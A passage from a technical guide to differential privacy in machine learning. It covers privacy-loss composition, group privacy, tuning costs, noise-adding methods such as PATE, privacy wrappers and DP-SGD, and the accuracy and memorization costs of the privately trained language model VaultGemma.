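When losses add, their exponentials multiply, so the values of ρ add. Gaussian noise has ρ = μ²/2, and any purely ε-differentially private mechanism has ρ of at most ε²/2. The accountant then converts the total ρ back into ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Steinke proves his version of advanced composition this way. For 100 steps with ε = 0.1 each, the total ρ is 0.5 and the total ε is 5.30. A sharper conversion, also in Steinke's chapter, gives 4.73.

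Rényi differential privacy uses the same moments but keeps a separate limit for each value of t. For each t, the limits add up each time the data are used, and the final guarantee comes from the t that gives the smallest ε. Keeping separate limits helps when the moments do not follow the Gaussian pattern, as when each training step uses a random sample of the records.

| What the accountant knows about each of 100 steps | Method | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
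|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | Basic composition | 10 (with δ = 0) |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | Advanced composition, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan | 5.85 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | Advanced composition, Steinke | 5.30 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | Concentrated DP, sharper conversion | 4.73 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | Optimal composition | 4.31 |
| Gaussian noise, μ = 0.1 | One (ε, δ) pair per step | about 33 |
| Gaussian noise, μ = 0.1 | Gaussian DP | 4.38 |

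The total ε also depends on whether the accountant converts to ε before or after adding up the privacy losses. The Census Bureau had ρ = 2.56 for its data on persons and ρ = 0.07 for its data on housing units. Terada and colleagues found that the published ε of 19.61 is the sum of two separate conversions, 17.14 and 2.47. Adding the values of ρ first and converting once gives 17.44. Each separate conversion used δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the δ values also add, so 19.61 strictly belongs with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

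### Steps that depend on earlier results

In most uses of composition, each step depends on earlier results. A training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, and an analyst chooses the next question after seeing the last answer.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan model this as a game. A single hidden coin toss selects "left" or "right" for all rounds. In each round, an adversary picks a private mechanism and two neighbouring datasets, one left and one right, and sees the mechanism's result on the dataset the coin selected. The adversary can use earlier results to choose the next round, and tries to work out how the coin fell. The datasets may change between rounds, so the game also covers a person whose records are held by a hospital, a bank and an employer that never coordinate.

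Advanced composition holds in this game with the same formula. Whatever the earlier results were, the next loss still lies between −ε and ε, and its average has the same limit. The inequality that Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan use to bound the total does not require the losses to be independent. If someone's data enter 10,000 releases over a lifetime and the total should stay at ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, each release can have ε = 0.0001 under the simple sum and 0.002 under Steinke's formula, about twenty times as much.

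In Murtagh and Vadhan's version of the game, the list of privacy parameters is fixed before the first round, so the adversary cannot change it during the game. The original total still covers an analyst who stops early, because a skipped step is the same as a step that ignores the data, but it does not cover one who adds steps because the results are disappointing.

### Groups of records

Composition limits what many results reveal about one record, while the group rule from the first section limits what one result reveals about k records. It turns ε into kε, and δ grows much faster. To find the new δ, we can pass through a chain of datasets that each differ from the last by one record, and apply the definition k times. Every step multiplies the δ that has built up so far by e^ε and adds another δ, so the total is

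δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

If one run has ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee for a group of ten people has ε = 10 and δ = 0.13. Ten runs on one person's data would also give ε = 10, but with a δ of only 0.0001.

The same difference appears with Gaussian noise. A group of k records can move the result of a single run k times as far as one record can, so μ grows by a factor of k. Over k runs, μ grows only by a factor of √k, because each run draws fresh noise. With μ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one hundred runs have a total ε of about 4.4, while a group of one hundred records has an ε of about 92 in a single run.

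### The cost of tuning

Designers usually choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), by training many models with different settings and keeping the best one. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* warns that the whole procedure is private only if this choice is also private. An ε that covers only the final training run leaves out the privacy loss from choosing the settings.

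Suppose a designer trains 50 models on the same data and publishes only the best. Each run, including the score used to rank the model, has ε = 0.1. By basic composition, publishing all 50 models and their scores would have an ε of at most 5. Picking the best is post-processing, so the same limit applies to publishing only that model. The actual ε can come close to 5, because if the best model is poor, all 50 runs went badly. If Jane's record makes one bad run e^0.1 times as likely, it makes 50 bad runs e^5 times as likely.

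Hiding the number of runs reduces the cost sharply. Let each run pick its settings at random from a list, and after each run let the designer stop with probability γ. The designer then publishes only the best model, and keeps the number of runs secret. For a given model y, let a be the probability that one run does no better than y, and b the probability that it does strictly worse, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. Adding up over all possible numbers of runs, the probability of publishing y is

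γ(a − b) / ( [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − a)] · [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − b)] ).

Here a − b, 1 − a and 1 − b are probabilities of events in a single run, so changing one record multiplies each of them by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The expression therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε). With ε = 0.1 the total is 0.3, whatever the average number of runs. A poor result now reveals less, because it may only mean that there were few runs.

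Tuning on public data costs nothing, since it does not touch the private records.

### Why composition cannot measure an ordinary learner

Composition theorems combine the privacy guarantees for the parts of a procedure into a guarantee for the whole. The guarantee for each part must come separately, usually from a known sensitivity and noise that a designer has added.

Ordinary training has almost no privacy guarantee after many steps. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of records. Suppose each batch has 100 of 100,000 records and the designer adds no noise. Jane's record affects a step only if it is in the batch, which happens with probability 0.001, so each step is (0, 0.001)-differentially private. By the theorem of Kairouz and colleagues, k such steps have a total δ of 1 −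 0.999^k. This is 0.63 after 1,000 steps and 0.99995 after 10,000, which rules out almost nothing. Allowing a larger ε does not help, because a step that uses her record can produce weights that would be impossible without it.

A total ε too large to be useful does not prove that the learner leaks private information. Composition assumes an observer who sees the result of every step, but an outsider often sees only the final model. Hiding the other results is a form of post-processing, and sometimes it is what makes the procedure private. For example, the Laplace mechanism computes an exact count, which has no finite ε, then adds noise and publishes only the noisy count, which is ε-differentially private. Composing these two steps separately would give an infinite total for a private procedure.

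## How can an existing learner be made private?

Aubinais and colleagues describe a learning method that resembles the Laplace mechanism. They apply a mechanism M that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy to the output of a learner A, and treat the combination, M ∘ A, as an (ε, δ)-differentially private learner.

That conclusion needs a condition. M's guarantee applies to inputs that differ in one record, but if A processes the data first, changing one record may change everything M receives. Suppose A divides each of the 100,000 incomes in a dataset by the largest one. Replacing the richest person's record can change all 100,000 values, and the group rule then weakens M's guarantee from ε to 100,000ε. M protects the original records only if its noise covers the largest change that one record can cause in A's output. No such condition applies when M processes the data first and A trains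 on the result.

### Adding noise before learning

If the learner A is trained only on the output of a private mechanism, training is post-processing, so the model is at least as private as that output, even if A memorises every record.

This order often greatly reduces accuracy, because the noise added to each record has to protect everything in it. Suppose 100,000 people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and randomised response has to protect all of a person's answers together with ε = 1. If the ε values of the answers simply add up, each answer gets ε = 0.01, so people tell the truth 50.25% of the time. An estimate of the share of "yes" answers to one question then has a standard error of 32 percentage points.

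If the learner needs only the 100 totals, a designer can add Laplace noise to the totals instead. For the same ε, each total is off by 100 on average, or 0.1 percentage points. Randomised response still has the advantage that nobody has to hold the true answers.

### Adding noise after learning

A learner that outputs the largest debt of anyone in its data outputs 0 if nobody has debts. Replacing one record with that of Jane Smith, who owes a million dollars, changes the output to 1,000,000. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 10 makes a count private with ε = 0.1, but here it gives ε = 100,000. Anyone who sees a published figure near a million knows that someone in the data has a huge debt. Reaching ε = 0.1 would require a scale of 10 million, which would make the published figure useless.

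Aubinais and colleagues study a learner that averages some function of the records, transforms the average and adds normal noise with a fixed standard deviation η. They prove that if a record can take any value, and the function and the transformation can both reach every value, this learner is not (ε, δ)-differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

To see why, fix every record except one. Changing that record can move the noise-free result as far as we like. Let m and m′ be the first weight for D and D′ before the noise, with m below m′, and let S be the set of models whose first weight is at most t. Then

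Pr[A(D) ∈ S] = Φ((t − m)/η) and Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] = Φ((t − m′)/η).

If t is halfway between m and m′, the probability under D approaches 1 and the probability under D′ approaches 0 as the distance between m and m′ grows. The inequality in the definition eventually fails, whatever ε and δ are.

The proof relies on the numbers having an unlimited range. Suppose the learner publishes the average of 100,000 numbers, and the designer first limits each number to between −1 and 1. Replacing one record then moves the average by at most 0.00002. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002, ten times that maximum, makes the published average (0.46, 5 × 10⁻⁸)-differentially private, like a single Gaussian step in the previous section.

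### Output perturbation

Output perturbation means training a model as usual and adding noise scaled to the learner's sensitivity. It works well when someone can prove that the sensitivity is small. For the regularised learner in the section on stability, with L = 1, λ = 0.01 and 100,000 records, replacing one record moves the weights by at most 0.002. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the classical Gaussian rule gives a standard deviation of

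0.002 · √(2 ln(1.25/10⁻⁶)) / 0.5 ≈ 0.021

for each weight. (The exact formula for the privacy profile allows about 0.016.)

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, from about 0.2 for 100 weights to about 21 for a million. By comparison, the weight vector of a logistic regression with this penalty has a length of at most 11.8, because any longer vector would give a higher objective than setting all the weights to zero.

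A long noise vector does not always ruin a model's predictions. A linear model scores a record by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. If the record's feature vector has length 1, the noise shifts this score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.021, whether the model has 100 weights or a million. This does not hold for nonlinear models in general, and noise of length 21 can change their behaviour completely.

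The sensitivity bound also assumes that training reaches the exact minimizer of the objective. Suppose training stops when the objective is within 10⁻⁶ of its minimum value. The objective rises by at least (λ/2)d² at a distance d from the minimizer, so the weights can still be 0.014 away from it. Two models trained on neighbouring datasets can then differ by 0.030, which is 15 times the bound the designer used. Stopping within 10⁻¹⁰ reduces the extra distance between the models to about 0.0003.

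Neural networks have no comparable bound, because their loss is not convex and changing one record may lead training to quite different weights. One solution is to add the noise at every step of training. The alternatives below treat the learner as a black box, running it without analysing how it works.

### Limiting the output

A designer can give any learner finite sensitivity by choosing a radius R and shrinking any trained weight vector longer than R to length R. Two weight vectors of length at most R differ by at most 2R, so adding noise scaled to 2R makes any learner's output private. If the learner is randomized, the bound holds for each possible value of its random choices, and therefore also on average.

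For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 21R, which overwhelms even a model with only one weight. More data does not reduce the noise, because the sensitivity bound, 2R, does not depend on the number of records.

Choosing R is also a problem. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) discusses the same choice for limits on the data. The largest values in real data are often orders of magnitude above the median. A tight limit distorts unusual cases, while a loose one requires far more noise than is needed to hide a typical person's data. If an analyst picks the limit by looking at the data without a private method, the formal guarantee no longer holds. With the debt learner, setting R to the length of the trained output would mean adding no noise when nobody has debts.

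### Sample-and-aggregate

The sample-and-aggregate method reduces the noise needed for privacy by splitting the data. The designer divides the records into k disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, scales any weight vector longer than R down to length R, and averages the weights. Replacing one record changes only one of the k models, so the average moves by at most 2R/k.

With R = 1 and 1,000 parts, the sensitivity is 0.002, the same as for the regularised learner, so the noise is again 0.021 per weight. This method does not need a convex loss, a penalty or an exact minimum, but with 100,000 records, each model learns from only 100. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) considers learners that output a single number, for which about 1/ε parts are enough. The result is then very roughly as accurate as a non-private one from εn of the n records, so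 at ε = 0.1 the designer loses the benefit of nine-tenths of the data.

For some problems, splitting the data among several models makes learning practically impossible. Steinke and Steinke give the example of parities. Each record has d random bits and a label indicating whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. With slightly more than d records, a learner can almost always find the subset by solving linear equations. With d − 10 records, the probability that the data determine whether a particular bit belongs to the subset is at most 2⁻¹⁰. If d = 100, a dataset of 1,000 records is ample, but 20 models trained on 50 records each learn practically nothing, and averaging them does not help.

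Averaging weights also makes little sense for neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and the average of their weights may compute a different function.

### Voting on predictions

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) combines predictions instead of weights. As *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* describes it, the designer trains a "teacher" model on each separate part of the data, with no privacy protection. Each teacher then votes on the class of a new example. The designer adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the vote counts and publishes only the class with the highest noisy count. Jane's record can influence only one teacher, so it can change only one vote on each example.

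Moving one vote from one class to another changes two counts by 1, so the sensitivity of the counts is 2. At ε = 0.1 per label, the Laplace noise has a scale of 20. With 250 teachers and two classes, the noise reverses a 200-to-50 vote with a probability of 0.13% and a 130-to-120 vote with a probability of 38%. PATE therefore works best on examples that a large majority of teachers label the same way.

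Each published label uses the data again. For 1,000 labels at ε = 0.1, the version of advanced composition from the previous section gives a total ε of about 20 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This calculation assumes the worst case for every vote. When the vote is 200 to 50, moving one vote to the minority label raises that label's chance of winning only from 0.13% to 0.14%, so the published label reveals almost nothing about any record. According to the guide, the privacy loss is very small when the teachers largely agree, so they can label many examples. But the amount of agreement is private information, so a designer who wants to report the lower loss has to calculate it in a private way.

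The designer can also use the labels to train another model on non-private examples. Using this model is post-processing, so its answers add no privacy loss. The teachers and their individual votes must stay secret.

### Privacy wrappers

Privacy wrappers can make an unknown learner private while keeping nearly all the data, which sample-and-aggregate does not, but they use more computation. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) describes a data holder who lets an untrusted analyst submit a program f. The wrapper runs f on the dataset D and on parts of it, and returns either a number close to f(D) or a refusal. It has to be differentially private for every program, including one written to leak a record.

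Their wrappers run f only on subsets of D missing at most λ records. The down sensitivity of f at depth λ is the largest difference between f(D) and f on any of these subsets. It can be small even when the ordinary sensitivity is infinite. For example, adding one record can move an average income by any amount if the record can take any value. But if 1,000 incomes span a range of $60,000, removing up to 10 of them moves the average by at most 60,000 × 10/990, or about $606.

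Adding noise scaled to the down sensitivity would not be private, because the scale depends on the data. For the debt learner it is 0 when nobody has debts, so the exact answer 0 would appear without noise. The wrapper called Sens-o-Matic avoids this problem in four steps:

1. Count the records, add Laplace noise to the count, and use it to set a minimum size. With high probability the minimum is between n − λ and n − λ/2, where n is the true count.
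2. Replace f by a function g, where g(D) is the largest value of f on any subset of D that has at least the minimum size. Adding a record to D only adds more subsets, so it can never lower g.
3. For each possible answer y, find the smallest number of records whose removal would bring g down to y or below. Because adding a record never lowers g, this number differs by at most 1 between neighbouring datasets, even if f itself jumps by a million.
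4. Choose an answer at random, strongly favouring the value that g reaches after about λ/4 removals.

With high probability, the answer lies between the smallest and largest values of f on the subsets that the wrapper may examine, so its error is at most the down sensitivity. In the debt example, g falls from a million to 0 when we remove Jane's record and stays at 0. Sens-o-Matic therefore almost always answers 0, whether or not she is in the data.

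The depth λ does not depend on the number of records. For pure differential privacy it is proportional to ln(k/β)/ε, where k is the number of possible answers and β is the probability that the answer falls outside the promised range. With ε = 1, k = 1,000 and β = 1%, the constants in the proof give a λ of about 194.

In Subset-Extension, Linder and colleagues' other main wrapper, the analyst claims that adding or removing one record changes f by at most c. Accuracy depends on this claim, but privacy does not. The wrapper looks for large subsets of D on which f obeys this limit, and refuses to answer if the largest is too small. Otherwise it uses these subsets to compute a substitute for f(D) that one record can change by at most a fixed multiple of c, then adds Laplace noise.

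If the claim is true, the substitute equals f(D), and the noise scale is proportional to c/ε, as it would be if the designer had proved the claim, though the constant is large (600 in the published algorithm). If the claim is false, the answer may be wrong or missing but is still private. For the debt learner and a claim of c = $1, the largest suitable subset contains everyone except Jane, so the substitute is close to 0 with or without her.

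### Why wrappers do not fit model training

A wrapper has to run f on more than 10²³ subsets if there are 1,000 records and λ is only 10, and on more than 10²⁰⁰ if λ = 194. If f trains a model, each subset is a separate training run, and at a million runs per second the runs for λ = 10 would take more than eight billion years.

Linder and colleagues prove a lower bound on λ for any wrapper, using a function f that returns the most common value in a dataset. If a dataset has λ + 1 identical records, every subset that the wrapper may examine gives the same value, so the wrapper cannot distinguish f from a constant function and has to return that value. There is one such dataset for each of the k possible values. By the same group-rule argument as for learning thresholds, a wrapper can be right on all of them only if λ is large enough. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0, k = 1,000 and β = 1%, λ has to be at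 least 11.

They also prove that, over a wide range of settings, the number of runs has to grow as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε. This holds even if the wrapper may run f on any dataset, and even if it needs to be accurate only for functions that actually have small sensitivity. An analyst can write a program that exceeds the sensitivity limit on only a few subsets, and the wrapper has to make enough runs to guard against this.

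Steinke and Steinke study methods between sample-and-aggregate and running f on nearly all the data. These methods train models on overlapping subsets, chosen so that for any t records, at least one subset contains none of them. t must be at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 115 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows the options for 100,000 records and t = 100.

| Subsets used for training | Records per model | Models to train |
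|---|---|---|
| 101 disjoint parts (sample-and-aggregate) | 990 | 101 |
| Every pair of 102 disjoint parts | 1,961 | 5,151 |
| Every subset that lacks 100 records | 99,900 | about 10³⁴² |

To make a yes-or-no prediction about one patient private, the designer can split the training records into 101 parts and train a model on each part and each pair of parts. The designer then finds the smallest number of parts to discard so that no model trained only on the remaining parts answers "yes". This number is 0 if every model answers "no" and 101 if every model answers "yes". Each record belongs to one part, so it changes the number by at most 1. The designer adds noise to the number and answers "yes" if the result is above the midpoint. Training on pairs doubles the data per model but requires 51 times as many training runs as training on single parts alone. Steinke and Steinke prove that, up to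 fairly small factors, no black-box method can do much better.

These wrappers also return only one number, which is enough for a prediction about one patient but not for a trained model with many weights. Wrapping each weight separately can produce combinations that no training run would give. For example, if f returns (0, 0) on some subsets and (1, 1) on others, separate wrappers may return (0, 1).

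*Private Evaluation of High-Dimensional Functions* (Afzali, Ashtiani and Smith, 2026) solves this problem with a wrapper for functions that return d numbers. With high probability, the wrapper returns a weighted average of values that f takes on subsets lacking at most λ records, which rules out (0, 1) in this example. However, λ grows at least as fast as d^2.5, which is 100,000 records for 100 weights and 10¹⁵ for a million weights, before counting the other factors.

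### What the new ε describes

All these methods produce a new learner whose ε the designer chooses in advance. For example, one learner might ignore its data and always return zeros, while another writes Jane's record into its weights. If the designer limits each learner's output to length 1 and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 21.2, both new learners are (0.5, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private. Before the change, the first had an ε of 0 and the second had no finite ε.

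Output perturbation uses the original learner's sensitivity, but a sensitivity of 0.002 is a distance between weights, not a level of privacy. If a hospital publishes noisy weights but uses the exact ones to answer patients' questions, the ε of the noisy weights does not apply to those answers.

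## How is a neural network trained privately, and what does privacy cost?

Output perturbation does not work well for a deep neural network, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move its final weights. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) note that noise scaled to the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness. They instead limit how much each record can affect each training step, and add noise at every step. Their algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), is now the standard way to train a neural network privately.

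### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, which is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight changed. It averages the gradients over a batch of records and moves the weights in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes how the batch is drawn and what happens before the weights move. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records and wants batches of about 1,000:

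1. **Sample.** Put each record in the batch independently with probability 0.01. The size of the batch varies, typically by about 30.
2. **Clip.** Compute a separate gradient for each record, and shrink any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. With C = 1 and a model with two weights, Jane Smith's gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
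3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 4, the standard deviation is 4.
4. **Average and move.** Divide by 1,000, the expected batch size, and use the result to update the weights. (The actual batch size would depend on whether Jane's record was in the batch.)

Adding or removing Jane's record changes the sum by at most 1, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism whose noise has a standard deviation of four times the sensitivity. After averaging, her record changes the gradient by at most 0.001, and the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.004. The guarantee holds even against someone who sees every noisy gradient, and it extends to the weights because updating them from those gradients is post-processing.

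Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but only after averaging them. One record with a huge gradient could then reverse the clipped average, moving it by 2, compared with 0.001 when each gradient is clipped separately. Clipping separately takes more computation because standard software is optimised to compute only the average.

In a model with a million weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 4, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, so a single step is mostly noise. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels over many steps, while the gradients keep pointing towards a lower loss.

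### Privacy from random sampling

Jane's record is in only about 1% of the batches, which makes each step more private. Let P₁ be the probability that a step's result falls in some set S when her record is in the batch, and P₀ the probability when it is not. If the hospital has her record, the overall probability is 0.99P₀ + 0.01P₁. If it does not, the probability is P₀. When the step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in the batch, P₁ is at most e^ε · P₀ + δ, so

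0.99P₀ + 0.01P₁ ≤ (1 + 0.01(e^ε − 1)) · P₀ + 0.01δ.

The same bound holds with the two datasets swapped. In general, sampling with probability q turns an (ε, δ) guarantee into (ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ). For example, sampling at 1% reduces a step's ε from 1 to 0.017. This is called amplification by subsampling, and it depends on keeping the membership of each batch secret.

Sampling greatly reduces ε over a whole training run. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 steps with σ = 4. If every record took part in every step, the rule for combining Gaussian steps would give μ = 0.25 · √10,000 = 25, which means an ε of about 420 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Abadi and colleagues analysed the same run with 1% sampling. Advanced composition, which treats each step as an (ε, δ) pair, gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. Both figures are for the same training procedure, and the second is lower because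 the moments accountant proves a tighter bound.

The moments accountant bounds the exponential moments of the privacy loss, as Rényi differential privacy does. A rough calculation with concentrated differential privacy comes close to its result. Without sampling, one step has ρ = 1/(2 · 4²) ≈ 0.031. Sampling multiplies the typical privacy loss by about q, so it multiplies ρ, which depends on the square of the loss, by about q² = 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, the total ρ is therefore about 0.031. Converting with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives ε ≈ 1.23.

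This shortcut fails for high moments because sampling doesn't protect Jane's record on the rare steps that use it, and high moments give those steps a lot of weight. The moments accountant avoids this problem by keeping a separate limit for each moment.

### When the code departs from the proof

The calculation above assumes that each record enters each batch independently, which is known as Poisson subsampling. Abadi and colleagues made this assumption "for ease of analysis", but noted that in practice people shuffle the records and cut the list into batches of equal size. Poisson subsampling is difficult with large datasets because it needs random access to data that may not fit in memory, and its batches vary in size, which slows down software built for fixed sizes. Many developers therefore trained on shuffled batches but reported the ε for Poisson subsampling.

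Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the difference can be large. They considered one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| How the batches are formed | ε |
|---|---|
| Poisson subsampling, Rényi accounting | below 3.43 |
| Poisson subsampling, tighter numerical accounting | below 1.96 |
| Shuffled batches | above 10.99 |
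| Fixed order, no randomness | about 11.00 |

In this setting, shuffling protects a record little more than if the attacker knew which batch it was in. One reason is that the other records can reveal which batch that is. Suppose Jane's clipped gradient is 1 and every other record's is −1. With batches of 1,000 records, Jane's batch sums to −998 and every other batch sums to −1,000. The difference is 2, although her gradient contributes only 1, because her record also takes the place of another. Under Poisson subsampling, the other records enter each batch independently of hers, so they don't reveal which batch she is in.

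Chua and colleagues constructed this worst case, but real training can also break the reported guarantee. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) attacked models trained on shuffled batches and measured an ε up to four times the reported value. In one experiment, a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1 had a measured ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, which is consistent with the reported value.

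There are two ways to close the gap. One is to run Poisson subsampling efficiently. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, do this with massively parallel computation, and the developers of the language model discussed below pad small batches and trim large ones to a fixed size. The other is to use a different sampling scheme and prove a guarantee for it. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) argues that Poisson subsampling is not the best choice when there is little noise, because it can put a record in many batches by chance. In that case, fixing how many times each record takes part matters more than making the sampling as random as possible.

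Better sampling cannot remove the need for noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that when training makes one pass over shuffled data in M steps, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) to prevent a substantial leak. For 10,000 steps, this minimum is 0.23. Below it, an attacker who sees every noisy gradient can, in the worst case, guess with at least 73% accuracy whether Jane's record was used. The same limit holds for Poisson subsampling, up to a constant factor.

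### What a private language model costs

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights released in September 2025, shows the cost of privacy when a model is trained with DP-SGD from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The dataset's 13 trillion tokens would fill about 13 billion such sequences, so δ is close to 1/n, far above the rule of thumb of 1/n². This is less alarming than it sounds because, with Gaussian noise, δ falls steadily as ε grows and is not a fixed chance of publishing a record.

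Most of the extra computation goes into large batches. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with σ = 0.614, using 2,048 of Google's AI chips. After averaging over the batch, the length of the noise vector is about 0.04 times the clipping threshold. With batches of 1,000 and the same σ, it would be about 19 times the threshold.

Larger batches use computation that could otherwise go to a larger model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights and fitted a formula for how the loss depends on model size, number of steps and noise. For a given amount of computation, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. Extra computation sometimes hardly helps unless ε or the dataset also grows.

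The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of a recent non-private model of the same size and an older, slightly larger one.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

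Google says private training now produces models comparable to non-private ones from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe. The gap is widest for general knowledge, as expected if privacy mainly keeps a model from learning details that appear in few places.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles on given topics and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model twice its size trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 XL, the older model in the table, scored 39.1%, although it was released before the articles were written. VaultGemma made false claims rather than just leaving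 out what it had not learned.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass. These thresholds would not apply to VaultGemma, because the invented facts took up only 580 sentences per pass, and the same noise would give a smaller ε in a larger dataset.

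### What the unit of privacy leaves out

VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a single sequence of text. In a blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. When the developers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately.

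Text that occurs several times has much weaker protection. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. By the group rule, seven copies of a sequence together have ε = 14 and δ = 0.00002, which is a very weak guarantee. A long document also has weaker protection, because it is split into several sequences, each with its own ε of 2.

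In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested memorization of repeated text using about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm how often it contained each passage. Still, the result is consistent with the guarantee, which offers little protection to text that many sequences share. For data with a clear owner, Sinha and McKenna recommend treating everything one user contributed as the unit of privacy.

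### What can be learned privately at all

Better algorithms, larger datasets or more computation may reduce some of these drawbacks. Learning theorists have asked which ones no private learning algorithm can avoid.

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) showed in *What Can We Learn Privately?* that a private learner choosing from a finite list of classifiers needs a number of records roughly proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, much as a non-private learner does. Their learner counts each classifier's training errors and picks one classifier at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · errors/2). One record changes each error count by at most 1, so it changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

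Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and ε = 1. The probability of picking a candidate with at least m more errors than the best one is at most 2¹⁰⁰ · e^(−m/2), which is below 1% for m = 148. With 100,000 records, 148 extra errors add about 0.15 percentage points to the error rate. However, the learner needs a lot of computing time because it has to score all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found an efficient private learner for parities, a problem on which sample-and-aggregate fails. This learner needs only about 1/ε times as much data as a non-private one. However, if each person randomises their own record before anyone collects it, as in randomised response, the amount of data needed to learn parities grows exponentially with the number of bits.

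Infinite lists of candidates can be impossible to learn privately. The earlier section on stability showed that no learner with pure differential privacy can find an unknown threshold on a line. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that a small δ does not help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any learner, there is a large set of points on which its predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the training examples, not on their exact positions.
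2. Take a dataset from this set and move one example to any of k positions in a gap between its neighbours. The learner's predictions must change noticeably at that example, wherever it is.
3. The k datasets differ from each other in one record, so privacy requires their output distributions to be close. But each distribution also reveals where the example is.
4. Both can be true only if k is not too large for the number of training records. On an infinite line, k can be as large as we like.

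The limit matters less on a computer, where numbers have finite precision. For n possible positions, the proof requires a number of records proportional to log* n, the number of times the logarithm must be applied, starting from n, before the result is 1 or less. For 64-bit numbers, log* n is 5. Pure differential privacy requires a number of records proportional to log n, which is 64 for the same numbers.

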